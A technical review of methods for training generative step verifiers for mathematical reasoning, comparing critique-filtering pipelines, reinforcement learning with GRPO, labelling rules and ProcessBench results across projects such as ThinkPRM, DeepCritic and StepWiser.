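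Song and colleagues ranked seven step classifiers by PRMBench and by best-of-8 selection, and found no relation between the two rankings (the rank correlation was −0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1). Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore of the seven, 47.0, but selected right answers 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 73.4% for a Qwen classifier whose PRMScore was 65.5. This is limited evidence, because all seven classifiers were within 2.4 points of each other at selection, and differences that small could easily be noise. But the comparison does show that best-of-N results can hide large differences in how well verifiers judge steps. Best-of-N results also depend on the solver, since no verifier can select a right answer that the solver never produced.

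Neither kind of test checks whether the critique is true. In the cosine problem, a verifier could name the third step and falsely claim that 568 − 360 isn't 208, and ProcessBench would still give it full credit. Ignoring the text allows testers to compare generative verifiers with step classifiers. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes a benchmark that also asks for an explanation and a correction of the error, but it scores only whether the model locates the error, because models that output only scores can't explain or correct it. When Fan and colleagues had two annotators read critiques from the lower-scoring TIPS model, built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 9 of the 47 critiques that correctly located the first error did not explain it accurately.

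## How can about a thousand synthetic critiques train a verifier?

Several prompted judges in the ProcessBench comparison beat most of the trained verifiers, so a capable enough model can check mathematics without further training. Smaller open models are much less reliable, and many of their failures have little to do with mathematics.

Khalifa and colleagues tried four open models as prompted judges before training them. One of these, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reasons at length before it answers. They asked it to critique each step and finish with a yes or no. It gave no usable verdict on 13.3% of the OlympiadBench solutions and 18.6% of the Omni-MATH solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family gave no usable verdict on more than half.

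Some of these outputs had the wrong format. Others drifted into solving the problem afresh. In one example, the problem asked for the value of the endless fraction

$$1 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cfrac{2}{1 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cdots}}},$$

which is $\sqrt{2}$. The 14B judge noticed that step 6 of the solution expanded a product wrongly, and it could have stopped there. Instead it began computing the value itself. It got $\sqrt{2}$ from algebra and 2.414 from a faulty numerical estimate, then went round in circles trying to reconcile the two. In another example, a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote the same garbled restatement of the problem over and over. The 14B judge's accurate critiques usually ran to less than 3,000 tokens, while many of the inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000, close to the output limit.

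The instruction also had a large effect. On OlympiadBench, QwQ scored 65.4 when told to look for the first wrong step, 50.6 when asked only for a yes or no after the critique, and 40.1 when asked to label every step. The highest-scoring instruction also produced the most unusable outputs, 18.3%.

### ThinkPRM's recipe

Khalifa and colleagues' remedy was to fine-tune the models on examples of well-behaved checking. They took problems and solutions from PRM800K, where people had already labelled the steps, and had QwQ write four critiques of each solution. They then discarded every critique that

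- lacked a readable verdict for any step,
- disagreed with the human label on any step, or
- ran to more than 4,096 tokens.

The researchers stopped collecting critiques when they had 1,000, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect solutions. They cut off anything QwQ had written after its last verdict.

The dataset covers 869 problems and contains about 8,100 step labels. Only 7.7% of the labels are "incorrect", because even a flawed solution usually has several sound steps before its first mistake, and QwQ was instructed to stop at that mistake. The critiques average 1,037 tokens, and the longest has 3,669. Many involve easy math. In one, QwQ checks a seven-step solution for the area of a square with a perimeter of 32 feet, and confirms that a square has four equal sides, that 32 divided by 4 is 8, and that 8 squared is 64.

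Training the 14B model took an hour and a half on a single A100, a standard data-centre chip, and QwQ took four and a half hours. For both, the team trained only a small set of added weights and kept the original ones fixed. They trained all the weights of the 1.5B and 7B models on four smaller chips, which took about half an hour and two hours respectively.

The table shows the scores before and after training. These scores almost certainly measure whether the verifier can tell a sound solution from a flawed one, not whether it finds the first error (see the previous section).

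| Starting model | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Unusable outputs on OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 → 76.3 | 5.4 → 75.7 | 51.4% → 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 → 73.4 | 45.7 → 74.0 | 18.2% → 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 → 87.3 | 67.8 → 85.7 | 13.3% → 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 → 73.1 | 55.5 → 73.2 | 7.9% → 15.1% |

The smallest model gained about 70 points, probably because the critiques taught it to use what it already knew by going through the steps in order, giving each verdict in the expected form and then stopping. A thousand critiques, many of them about school mathematics, can hardly have taught it enough new mathematics to explain the gain. After training, most critiques were between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long, which fits this explanation. QwQ is the exception because, although its scores rose, it gave more unusable outputs on OlympiadBench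 than before. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that training all of its weights would have fixed this.

The scores before fine-tuning also depend on the prompt. When the 14B judge was told to look for the first wrong step, it scored 77.7 and 76.6 before fine-tuning. Measured against those scores, fine-tuning added 9 or 10 points instead of 15 to 18. That is still a substantial gain for an hour and a half of training, but a better prompt alone could have produced part of the improvement in the table.

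Khalifa and colleagues also used the same procedure to collect 65,000 critiques and trained the 1.5B and 14B models on them. Both models got better at choosing among solutions to MATH problems than when trained on about a thousand critiques, but somewhat worse on tasks outside mathematics. The small dataset may therefore also have helped by changing the original model less.

### Checking every verdict or only the last

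The filter's strictest requirement is that every step verdict match the human label. A looser filter needs no step labels. It keeps a critique if the last verdict is right about the solution's final answer, and it ignores all earlier verdicts. A critique of the zero-power solution could then accept the misapplied rule in step 2, reject the answer in step 3, and still pass.

Khalifa and colleagues tested both rules by fine-tuning the 1.5B model on each set of critiques and using it in guided search. The looser rule kept 128,000 critiques and the stricter one kept 65,000. The verifier trained on the larger set did substantially worse, plausibly because guided search requires it to judge unfinished solutions and its training critiques had unreliable verdicts on the intermediate steps.

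Filtering on the final verdict alone may be no better than not filtering. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), which studies general-purpose generative reward models, compares training on 9,000 critiques with correct final verdicts to training on 9,000 unfiltered ones. Filtering didn't help enough to be worthwhile, and the main experiments use unfiltered data. This doesn't contradict the ThinkPRM result, because a correct final verdict is weak evidence that the checking behind it was sound, whereas eight or nine step labels constrain the whole critique.

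### Deeper critiques and more of them

Two other projects also started from PRM800K's human labels but changed how the critiques were written. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary models' critiques often repeat a step's reasoning and then approve it, without trying another way of checking. A judge that redoes a calculation by the same method is likely to make the same mistake.

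Their pipeline therefore has three stages, all using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model first critiques one step at a time. It then writes a second critique, which must either test the step by a different method or look for flaws in the first critique. For each step, the team sampled 16 second critiques and picked one at random from those whose verdict matched the human label. They kept a solution if every step had a matching critique. Finally, the model merges the two critiques into one text that reads as if a single author had stopped to reconsider and then continued.

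This produced about 4,500 critiques of whole solutions. The second critique mattered most for wrong steps, because the first had misjudged 565 of the 4,100 in the final dataset (14%), compared with only 3% of the correct steps. The merged critiques of these misjudged steps therefore show a verifier correcting its own judgment, which the fine-tuned model can learn to do. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the dataset raised its average F1 over six test sets, four of them from ProcessBench, from 34.1 to 54.1, close to the 54.6 of the 72B model that wrote the critiques.

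She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, trained their verifier on a much larger set of about 289,000 critiques. To produce them, they gave Llama-3.3-70B a checklist for each step: review the earlier steps, say what the current step is for, trace where its data come from, check it for consistency and redo the calculation. They sampled four critiques of each PRM800K case and kept those that agreed with the human label. In one example of the trained verifier's output, a solution takes the cube root of $(12t)^2$ and writes $12t^{2/3}$. The verifier redoes the calculation, finds that the 12 must also be raised to the power $2/3$, and rejects the step. Averaged over several critiques, the step's score was 0.30, while two step classifiers gave it 0.94 and 0.87.

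The R-PRM verifier scored 52.6 on ProcessBench with 12,800 training examples and 65.2 with the full set, which was about 22 times as large. Counting examples understates ThinkPRM's training data relative to R-PRM's, because each of ThinkPRM's thousand critiques covers about eight steps and each R-PRM analysis covers only one. Measured in step verdicts, ThinkPRM used around 8,000, and R-PRM's smallest training set had 12,800. ThinkPRM also started from models that already reasoned at length, while R-PRM and DeepCritic did not.

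Most pipelines throw away the critiques that fail the filter. She and colleagues put them to use in a second round of training, with a method called direct preference optimisation. It needs pairs of outputs for the same input, one better than the other. Here the better one, $Y^w$, is an analysis whose verdict matches the human label, and the worse one, $Y^l$, is an analysis of the same step whose verdict doesn't. The method first measures how far the probability of a text $Y$ has moved since this round of training began:

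$$\Delta(Y) = \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid x).$$

Training then minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(Y^w) - \Delta(Y^l)]\big)$ over all the pairs. In these formulas, $x$ is the problem with the steps so far, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the model gave it before this round. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the matching analysis becomes more probable relative to the other one.

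With 269,000 such pairs and no new labels, the ProcessBench score rose from 65.2 to 70.4. The verifier also became stricter. On OlympiadBench, it found the error in 60.2% of the flawed solutions, up from 48.6%, but accepted 67.8% of the correct ones, down from 77.3%.

### Replacing the human labels

ThinkPRM, DeepCritic and R-PRM all depend on labels that OpenAI paid people to write. Zhao and colleagues built GenPRM's training set without them, starting from 7,500 MATH problems with known answers. A 7B model wrote up to 2,048 solutions to each problem, stopping once it had produced both right and wrong ones. The researchers dropped problems that the model always or never solved.

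The labels began as Monte Carlo estimates, whose hard version accepts a false step if even one completion recovers from it. Zhao and colleagues instead looked at how much a step changes the chance of success:

$$P_t = \frac{\text{MC}(s_t, a_t)}{\text{MC}(s_t)}.$$

The numerator is the share of completions that reach the right answer when they start just after step $t$, and the denominator is the share that do so when they start just before it. A step counts as correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. Suppose six of eight completions of the zero-power problem succeed after step 1, but only one of eight succeeds after the false claim in step 2. The hard label would mark step 2 as correct, but the relative label marks it as incorrect because the ratio is $1/6$.

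The threshold has to allow some decline in the estimated success rate after a step. When Zhao and colleagues required a ratio of at least 1, the trained verifier averaged 72.3 on ProcessBench, slightly below the 73.2 it reached with hard labels. One likely reason is that the success rates are estimated from a limited number of completions, so a sound step can appear to lower them by chance. With the threshold at 0.8, the average was 75.2, two points above the hard-label result. Most of that gain came from the easy GSM8K problems, where the score rose from 72.9 to 78.7. On OlympiadBench, the score fell by one point.

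Even the improved label measures progress towards an answer, not correctness, so the pipeline also checks each step with QwQ-32B, a later release of the model that wrote ThinkPRM's critiques. QwQ-32B analyses each step, writes and runs a short program to test it, and at the end identifies the first wrong step, if there is one. Zhao and colleagues kept a solution only if these verdicts agreed with the relative labels on every step, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. The two methods make different kinds of mistakes, so their agreement is better evidence than either alone. But they probably disagree most on difficult or unusual steps, which would leave clear cases over-represented in the remaining examples.

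### Replacing the reference answers

GenPRM still needs problems with known answers. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement as well. They sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and had Qwen3-32B write 16 critiques of every solution without seeing the answer. They then labeled each step by majority vote, so if 11 critiques marked step 4 correct and five marked it incorrect, its label was "correct". For each solution, they randomly picked one critique whose verdicts all matched the majority's and used it as the training example.

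For comparison, they generated labels in five other ways and trained the same 14B model on each set. One version of the trained verifier wrote critiques with its verdicts, and another gave only the step labels. The table shows the average ProcessBench scores.

| Source of the training labels | Verifier gives labels only | Verifier writes critiques |
|---|---|---|
| One critique | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One critique, then revised by the same model | 65.8 | 62.1 |
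| One critique, written with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 critiques, vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 critiques, vote on the final verdict, chosen critique then revised | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 16 critiques, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The headline result, 67.5 against 66.4 with reference answers, belongs to a verifier that writes no critiques. The generative version has a larger advantage, 65.7 against 63.2, but both of its scores are lower. A one-point gap could be chance, but voting on steps scored highest for both verifiers.

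Giving the model the right answer helped less than voting. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer distracts the model from the steps, so it tends to approve flawed steps when the solution reaches the right answer and reject sound ones when it doesn't. The comparison isn't quite even, however, because the model wrote only one critique with the reference answer. Sixteen such critiques might have done better still.

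To check the labels, Rahman and colleagues annotated 788 steps without seeing the synthetic labels. Single critiques matched their annotations on 76% of the steps, and the majority vote of 16 critiques matched on 89%. If the critiques were each right 76% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the vote would be right on about 98% of the steps. Some of the shortfall may come from errors or judgement calls in the annotations. The rest suggests that the critiques often share a mistake, which voting can't correct. For example, if most of them state the rule about the power 0 and approve step 2 of the zero-power solution, their error becomes the training label.

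The method doesn't need a stronger model to write the critiques. When Rahman and colleagues wrote them with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model the same size as the one they were training, step voting still raised the score from 61.8 to 65.1.

### What a filter on verdicts lets through

All five pipelines choose critiques by their verdicts, and none checks whether the reasons are true. A verdict has only two values, so a critique can easily get it right by accident. In a correct solution, a critique that marks every step correct without examining any matches all the labels. Nearly half of ThinkPRM's training examples are correct solutions. The filter is stricter on flawed solutions, where a critique must accept every step before the first error and reject the step containing it, but its reason for rejecting that step can still be false.

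Repeated sampling makes this worse. DeepCritic's pipeline draws up to 16 second critiques for a step and needs only one with the right verdict. If a step is so hard that the model gets the verdict right one time in ten, largely by luck, at least one of 16 attempts will still match the label about 81% of the time. The extra attempts help the pipeline find good critiques of difficult steps, but they also give bad critiques more chances to pass.

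In one example that Yang and colleagues present as a success, the trained verifier reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution writes the sum as $4x + 12 = y^2$, where $x$ is the first integer, and concludes that $y-2$ and $y+2$ must both be divisible by 4. The paper marks this step as an error. The verifier also rejects it, on the grounds that the claim is too strong and $y$ only has to be even.

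The claim is actually true, but the critique doesn't account for $x$ being even. If $y = 2k$, then $x = k^2 - 3$, which is even only when $k$ is odd, so $y-2$ and $y+2$ are both multiples of 4. The smallest sum is $6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36$, where $y$ is 6 and the two numbers are 4 and 8. One could argue for rejecting the step because the solution doesn't properly justify its conclusion, but the critique rejects it by wrongly claiming that the conclusion is false. This critique comes from the finished verifier, not its training data, but a filter on verdicts would still have kept it.

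Few projects have measured how many critiques in their training data have the right verdict but faulty content. *Critique to Verify* (2025) checked critiques that had already passed a filter on their final verdicts. A human reader found the content sound in 80% of a sample of 30, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, put the figure at 83%. So about one critique in five had the right verdict and faulty content. With a sample of 30, the true share of sound critiques could be anywhere from about 60% to just over 90%. Filtering on every step would probably work better than filtering on the final verdict.

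A filter can also check whether the explanation itself is useful. *FaithLens* (2025), a paper on detecting unsupported claims in generated text, keeps an explanation only if it raises the probability that the model in training gives to the correct label. This removes empty critiques, such as those that merely repeat the step, but it wouldn't reliably remove false ones. A critique that rejected step 2 of the zero-power solution by claiming that $5^{6431564}$ is negative could still make the label "incorrect" more probable, and so pass.

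## What does reinforcement learning add to the training?

The pipelines described so far collect critiques and then train on them, whereas in reinforcement learning the verifier writes new critiques throughout training. Software compares each verdict with a reference label, so this method needs labels but no example critiques. The next update makes the critiques that reached the right verdict more probable.

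### How GRPO trains a verifier

The projects in this section all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 for training solvers. For each input, the current model writes a group of $G$ critiques. Each receives a reward $r^{(i)}$, usually 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it isn't. The *advantage* of a critique is its reward minus the group's average:

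$$A^{(i)} = r^{(i)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r^{(j)}.$$

Suppose the verifier writes four critiques of step 2 in the zero-power problem. In one, it rejects the step because the base is 0, and in the other three, it approves the step. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct critique has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. The update makes every token of the correct critique more probable and every token of the others less probable. Some older methods train a separate network to supply the baseline. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need that network, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Some versions also divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards in the group.

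To keep a single update from changing the model too much, GRPO maximises a clipped quantity for each token $t$:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the critique. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good critique by more than 20% at a time has no added benefit.

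All the tokens in a critique share one advantage, so training makes a false sentence more probable if the verdict after it is right. If all four verdicts on an input agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. This happens more easily with verifiers than with solvers, because a verdict on a step has only two possible values.

### StepWiser: a reward for every step

Xiong and colleagues reward StepWiser's verdict on each chunk of a solution. To make the labels, they selected 40,000 problems that their solver sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and had it complete each solution 16 times from the end of every chunk. They then compared three ways of turning the success rates into labels. One was the hard Monte Carlo label, which accepts a chunk if any completion succeeds. Another was a ratio of success rates after and before the chunk, as in GenPRM. The third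 rule accepts a chunk if

$$Q_t + \alpha\,\big[B(Q_t) - B(Q_{t-1})\big] > 0, \qquad B(Q) = 1-(1-Q)^4,$$

where $Q_t$ is the success rate after chunk $t$ and $B(Q)$ is the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. The constant $\alpha$ was 0.8 for the 7B model. In the earlier illustration, the success rate in the zero-power problem fell from 6/8 to 1/8 at the false step. $B$ then falls from 0.996 to 0.414, and the total is $0.125 - 0.8 \times 0.582 = -0.34$, so the step counts as wrong.

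The table shows average ProcessBench scores for the 7B models. The classifiers learned from the same labels by ordinary fine-tuning.

| Labelling rule | Step classifier | StepWiser |
|---|---|---|
| Any completion succeeds | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Ratio of success rates | 35.7 | 60.5 |
| Success rate plus change | 39.7 | 61.9 |

The gap between 39.7 and 61.9 reflects two differences, since StepWiser both writes critiques and learns by reinforcement. A version trained by reinforcement without critiques scored 47.9 with the ratio labels, so critiques and reinforcement probably both contribute. The better labels raised StepWiser's score by about eight points but barely improved the classifier's.

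These scores aren't strictly comparable with official ProcessBench scores because Xiong and colleagues separate flawed from sound solutions by whether the final answer is right. Their percentages on the harder subsets fit groups of exactly 500 solutions, and ProcessBench has 500 solutions with right final answers and 500 with wrong ones in each of those subsets. On Omni-MATH, about half the solutions in their "correct" group contain a wrong step. Scores within the table can still be compared with each other.

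Training this way took a lot of compute. With the 7B model, labelling took about 14 days on eight A100 chips and reinforcement learning took another five, or roughly 3,600 chip-hours in total. Fine-tuning the 14B ThinkPRM took 1.5 chip-hours, not counting the time to generate its critiques. Using self-contained chunks reduced the labelling, because there were 3.5 million pieces to label instead of the 5.5 million produced by splitting at blank lines. The chunks also raised the smaller verifier's score from 31.0 to 36.2 with the ratio labels, but left the classifier's score almost unchanged.

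### When one verdict is too common

A verifier can earn a good average reward by always giving the more common verdict. With the smaller solver, the hard Monte Carlo rule labelled 70.2% of the chunks correct. Xiong and colleagues therefore discarded examples from the larger class until the two classes were the same size. Without this balancing, the 7B score fell from 60.5 to 47.9 with the ratio labels and from 61.9 to 49.4 with the best rule.

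The verifier had become too lenient. With the ratio labels, its accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 57.2% to 29.8% for solutions with wrong answers and rose from 48.2% to 65.8% for those with right answers. The label imbalance that caused this may have been small. Xiong and colleagues report that 56.5% of the labels under the ratio rule were "correct", at least for one setting of the threshold.

Zha, Gao and colleagues (2025) had the opposite problem in *RL Tango*, where they trained a solver and a verifier together, updating the verifier once for every three updates of the solver. Most of the solver's answers were wrong early in training, and the verifier soon rejected everything. The team fixed this by weighting critiques of correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of each kind's frequency, so that critiques of the rarer kind counted more.

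Even with balanced data, a verifier can start giving the same verdict every time it judges a given input. StepWiser's 7B model began to produce four identical verdicts for the same chunk, so the advantages were zero and progress stopped after about 200 updates. Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unusual critiques with correct verdicts gain probability faster. Training then continued to 800 updates.

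### TIPS: a reward for the final verdict only

Fan and colleagues train without step labels. In TIPS, the verifier writes a critique, labels every step itself, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Only this last prediction affects the reward, but the verifier's step labels still change during training because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the output. The idea is that a model that checks steps carefully will judge the final answer correctly more often, so rewarding correct predictions should also reinforce careful checking.

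Reinforcement learning used 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, once each, over 100 updates. It raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's from 63.8 to 77.7. Outcome labels alone don't explain these gains. Fan and colleagues also trained two older kinds of step scorer on outcome labels, starting from the same Instruct model, and these reached only 45.3 and 41.5 with 197,000 examples.

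TIPS training improved the verifiers' checking in particular. Fan and colleagues tested whether the verifiers had simply become better at solving problems, which would let them compare their own answer with the solver's. The training barely changed the models' own results on two recent competitions: the Thinking model went from 80.0% to 80.8% on AIME 2026, and the Instruct model stayed at 53.3%. The team also trained the Instruct model to solve problems, using reinforcement learning on its answers. Its AIME score rose to 55.8%, but its ProcessBench score slipped to 62.8.

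Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the Thinking model scored 52.1 on the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 70.1 on the harder problems in MATH. A model that solves most of the problems in a difficult competition shouldn't find GSM8K harder than MATH. Like the models behind ThinkPRM, it may have been checking badly for other reasons, such as ignoring the required format or applying the wrong standard to a step, and training can fix those faults quickly.

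### What the theory guarantees

Fan and colleagues support their reasoning with a result from information theory:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) \;-\; H_b(P_e) \;-\; H(D \mid Y,R).$$

$Z$ is the critique, $Y$ is the set of true step labels, and $D$ is the true outcome. $R$ is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts writing. The left side measures how much the critique reveals about the step labels beyond what $R$ already contains. On the right:

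- $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the critique. It is high when the model can't judge the solution at a glance.
- $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of the verifier's error rate $P_e$. It is zero if the final verdict is always right and one bit if it is right half the time.
- $H(D \mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if someone revealed the true step labels.

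The proof has two parts. First, if $R$ leaves the outcome uncertain but the verdict is usually right, the critique must have supplied the missing information. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links error rates to uncertainty, shows that it supplied at least $H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e)$. Second, information about the outcome is also information about the steps, except for the part of the outcome that the steps don't determine, so the last term is subtracted to account for that part.

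For example, suppose both outcomes are equally likely before the critique, so that the first term is one bit, and the step labels leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. With an error rate of 5%, the critique must carry at least $1 - 0.29 - 0.2 = 0.51$ bits about the step labels. With an error rate of 20%, this minimum falls to 0.08 bits.

Each term corresponds to a way the method can fail. If wrong solutions look different from right ones, perhaps because they are longer, the model can guess the outcome without checking anything, and the first term is small. If training doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, the second term stays large. The third term is large when success depends only loosely on the individual steps. Fan and colleagues say this is why the gains were smaller on AI agents' tasks, at 2.5 to 5.4 points. They add that a weak model may be unable to express what it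 needs to know as sound step-by-step checking.

They also argue that the third term is small in mathematics because the steps nearly determine the answer. This is less true of hard problems. In ProcessBench, about one in six flawed solutions to MATH problems still reaches the right answer, compared with about one in three for Omni-MATH.

Even when its conditions hold, the inequality can guarantee at most one bit of information about the step labels, because the outcome has only two possible values. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution, or establishing that there is none, can take up to 3.5 bits. A critique consisting only of the words "this solution is wrong" could satisfy the inequality, because knowing that some step is wrong is information about the step labels. So could a critique that consisted of a new solution and a comparison of the answers. The theory is consistent with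 TIPS learning to locate errors, but only the ProcessBench results show that it does.

### When step judgments decay

Fan and colleagues used the TIPS reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a related model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long reasoning from its R1 model. In the R1-trained model, accuracy on outcomes and the ProcessBench score for step judgments both rose and then levelled off. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, outcome accuracy rose quickly, but the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell.

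Fan and colleagues suspect that the model took a shortcut, learning to tell that a solution goes wrong somewhere without working out where. With their reward, the model could note in its critique of the zero-power solution that the answer should be 0, correctly predict that the solution fails, and label the steps carelessly without being penalized.

An example from RL Tango shows how much an outcome reward can overlook. Its verifier also receives credit for its final verdict and for following the required format, but not for its step judgments. The problem asks for how many integers $n$ the expression

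$$\sqrt{\frac{\log (n^2) - (\log n)^2}{\log n - 3}}$$

is a real number, using base-10 logarithms. The solution gives 1,000. The right answer is 901: $n = 1$ and the integers from 100 to 999. The verifier rejects the solution, which is correct, but it objects to counting $n = 1$, where the expression is simply 0. Its own count of the remaining integers is 899, because it leaves out 100. The verdict alone would still earn full credit.

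To catch the decay without step labels, Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the critiques get shorter, and they report that this helped in their experiments. Shorter critiques are a plausible sign that the model has stopped checking every step, but someone with even a small set of step labels could check for the decay directly.

### Does training on fixed critiques stall?

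Xiong and colleagues argue that verifiers need reinforcement learning because training on a fixed set of critiques soon stops helping. Their 1.5B model scored 23.1 on ProcessBench after fine-tuning on filtered critiques, compared with 24.1 for a classifier. With reinforcement learning, the same model scored 36.2. The fine-tuned verifier's training loss levelled off early, and they saw the same pattern at 7B, although they give no score for the fine-tuned 7B verifier.

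In ThinkPRM, training on a thousand fixed critiques improved a model of the same size by about 70 points, which seems to contradict this. But that gain was almost certainly in judging whole solutions, not in locating errors, and it came largely from eliminating unusable outputs. ThinkPRM also started from a model that already reasoned at length.

The training critiques also differed. ThinkPRM's came from a 32B model and had to match human labels on every step. StepWiser's fine-tuned version apparently learned from critiques that the 1.5B model itself wrote. Each of these critiques contained a single verdict on one chunk, so a guessed verdict had about an even chance of passing the filter.

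DeepCritic helps separate these explanations, because Yang and colleagues used both kinds of training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length by default. Fine-tuning on a 72B model's critiques raised the smaller model's average score on the four ProcessBench subsets from 32.7 to 52.4. They then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for naming the first wrong step or correctly reporting that there was none. This raised the score to 61.9 with 14,200 automatically labelled solutions, or to 66.3 with 40,700 human-labelled ones.

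For the automatic labels, Yang and colleagues used a stricter rule than the usual Monte Carlo one. They marked a step as the first error only if every completion from that step and from all later steps failed, while more than half of the completions from each earlier step succeeded. They discarded wrong solutions that didn't fit this pattern.

Fixed critiques can therefore teach a model a lot even if it doesn't already reason at length, at least when a much larger model writes them. Rahman and colleagues found that at 14B, a teacher of the same size can be enough. StepWiser's failure at 1.5B probably has more to do with weak critiques and a weak filter than with fine-tuning itself. But reinforcement learning added 10 to 14 points to DeepCritic after fine-tuning, so it does more than make up for poor training critiques. Khalifa and colleagues chose not to try reinforcement learning on ThinkPRM,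 to keep their method simple.

### Why outcome rewards gave such different results

RL Tango's verifier, trained with a reward for the final verdict and format, scored 43.9 on ProcessBench. Xiong and colleagues cite this score as evidence that rewarding individual steps works much better, but TIPS reached 85.2 with a reward similar to RL Tango's.

| Verifier | Starting model | What the reward checks | ProcessBench |
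|---|---|---|---|
| RL Tango | Qwen2.5-7B | final verdict and format | 43.9 |
| StepWiser | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | verdict on each chunk | 61.9 (own split) |
| DeepCritic, automatic labels | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | position of first error | 61.9 |
| DeepCritic, human labels | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | position of first error | 66.3 |
| TIPS | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | final verdict | 77.7 |
| TIPS | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | final verdict | 85.2 |

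The starting model probably accounts for most of the difference. Both Qwen3 models scored above 60 before TIPS training, well above RL Tango's final score. Zha and colleagues started from a base model with no instruction training and didn't fine-tune it first. They give no score for it before training, but the instruction-trained version scored 32.6 as a prompted judge. Their final score was about 11 points higher than that, a gain not far below the 14 points that TIPS added to Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

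The decay that Fan and colleagues saw in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests the same thing, since they used the TIPS reward and only the model was weaker. A lack of data is an unlikely explanation, because RL Tango's 40 warm-up updates alone, at 256 problems each, covered more problems than the entire TIPS training set.

An outcome reward can also improve step judgments in a weak model if the task is simple enough. Zha and colleagues trained a 1.5B solver and verifier on joining the last letters of a list of words, where each step extracts one letter and a single wrong letter makes the answer wrong. The verifier's step judgments improved steadily, although only its final verdicts affected the reward. When the researchers froze the solver, the verifier's progress soon levelled off, perhaps because it no longer received new kinds of solution. TIPS did well with a fixed set of solutions, so a changing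 solver isn't essential for every model.

For models of the Qwen2.5-7B generation, the table shows better results with rewards based on step labels, though DeepCritic also used a 72B teacher and StepWiser used a different scoring split. None of these projects trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a reward for each step, so it is unknown whether step labels would still help a stronger starting model.

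## Does writing the critique beat classifying steps, and does it save labels?

The case for generative step verifiers combines two claims, that writing a critique makes the verdicts more accurate and that it reduces the number of labels needed for training. Either claim could be true without the other. A generative verifier might do well with very few labels but be less accurate than a step classifier once labels are plentiful. It might also be more accurate but save no labels, if collecting its training critiques took as many labels as training a classifier.

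### Eight thousand labels against 712,000

To test whether writing critiques saves labels, Khalifa and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM on sets of 500 and 1,000 critiques, which used about 4,000 and 8,000 step labels from PRM800K. They also trained step classifiers from the same base model on 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 98,000 labelled solutions. The largest set is all of PRM800K's training data, with about 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM with 1,000 critiques beat even the classifier trained on this full set, by up to 8 points on ProcessBench.

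That comparison almost certainly uses the easier whole-solution score. The advantage looks smaller on the official ProcessBench score, where Fan and colleagues list ThinkPRM-14B at 59.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen classifier trained on PRM800K at 56.5. ThinkPRM is 2.9 points behind on the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 8.6 ahead on Omni-MATH. The two models differ in size and starting point, so the overall lead isn't strong evidence that critiques are more accurate. Still, 1,000 critiques were enough to match a classifier that learned from about 264,000 human-labelled samples.

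ThinkPRM-14B matched or beat the classifier in best-of-N selection on MATH and the 2024 AIME competition, at every number of solutions tried. In guided search on MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter version beat its classifier by about 5 points. The tests were small, with only 100 problems for MATH, so a 5-point lead there means about five more problems solved. The gains on MATH came mainly from the three hardest of its five difficulty levels, where the classifier struggled.

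ThinkPRM got better at mathematics when trained on 65,000 critiques, but to collect that many, Khalifa and colleagues ran their pipeline over all of PRM800K, the same pool of labels used for the full classifier. A small set of labels was therefore enough to train a good verifier, but not the best one for mathematics.

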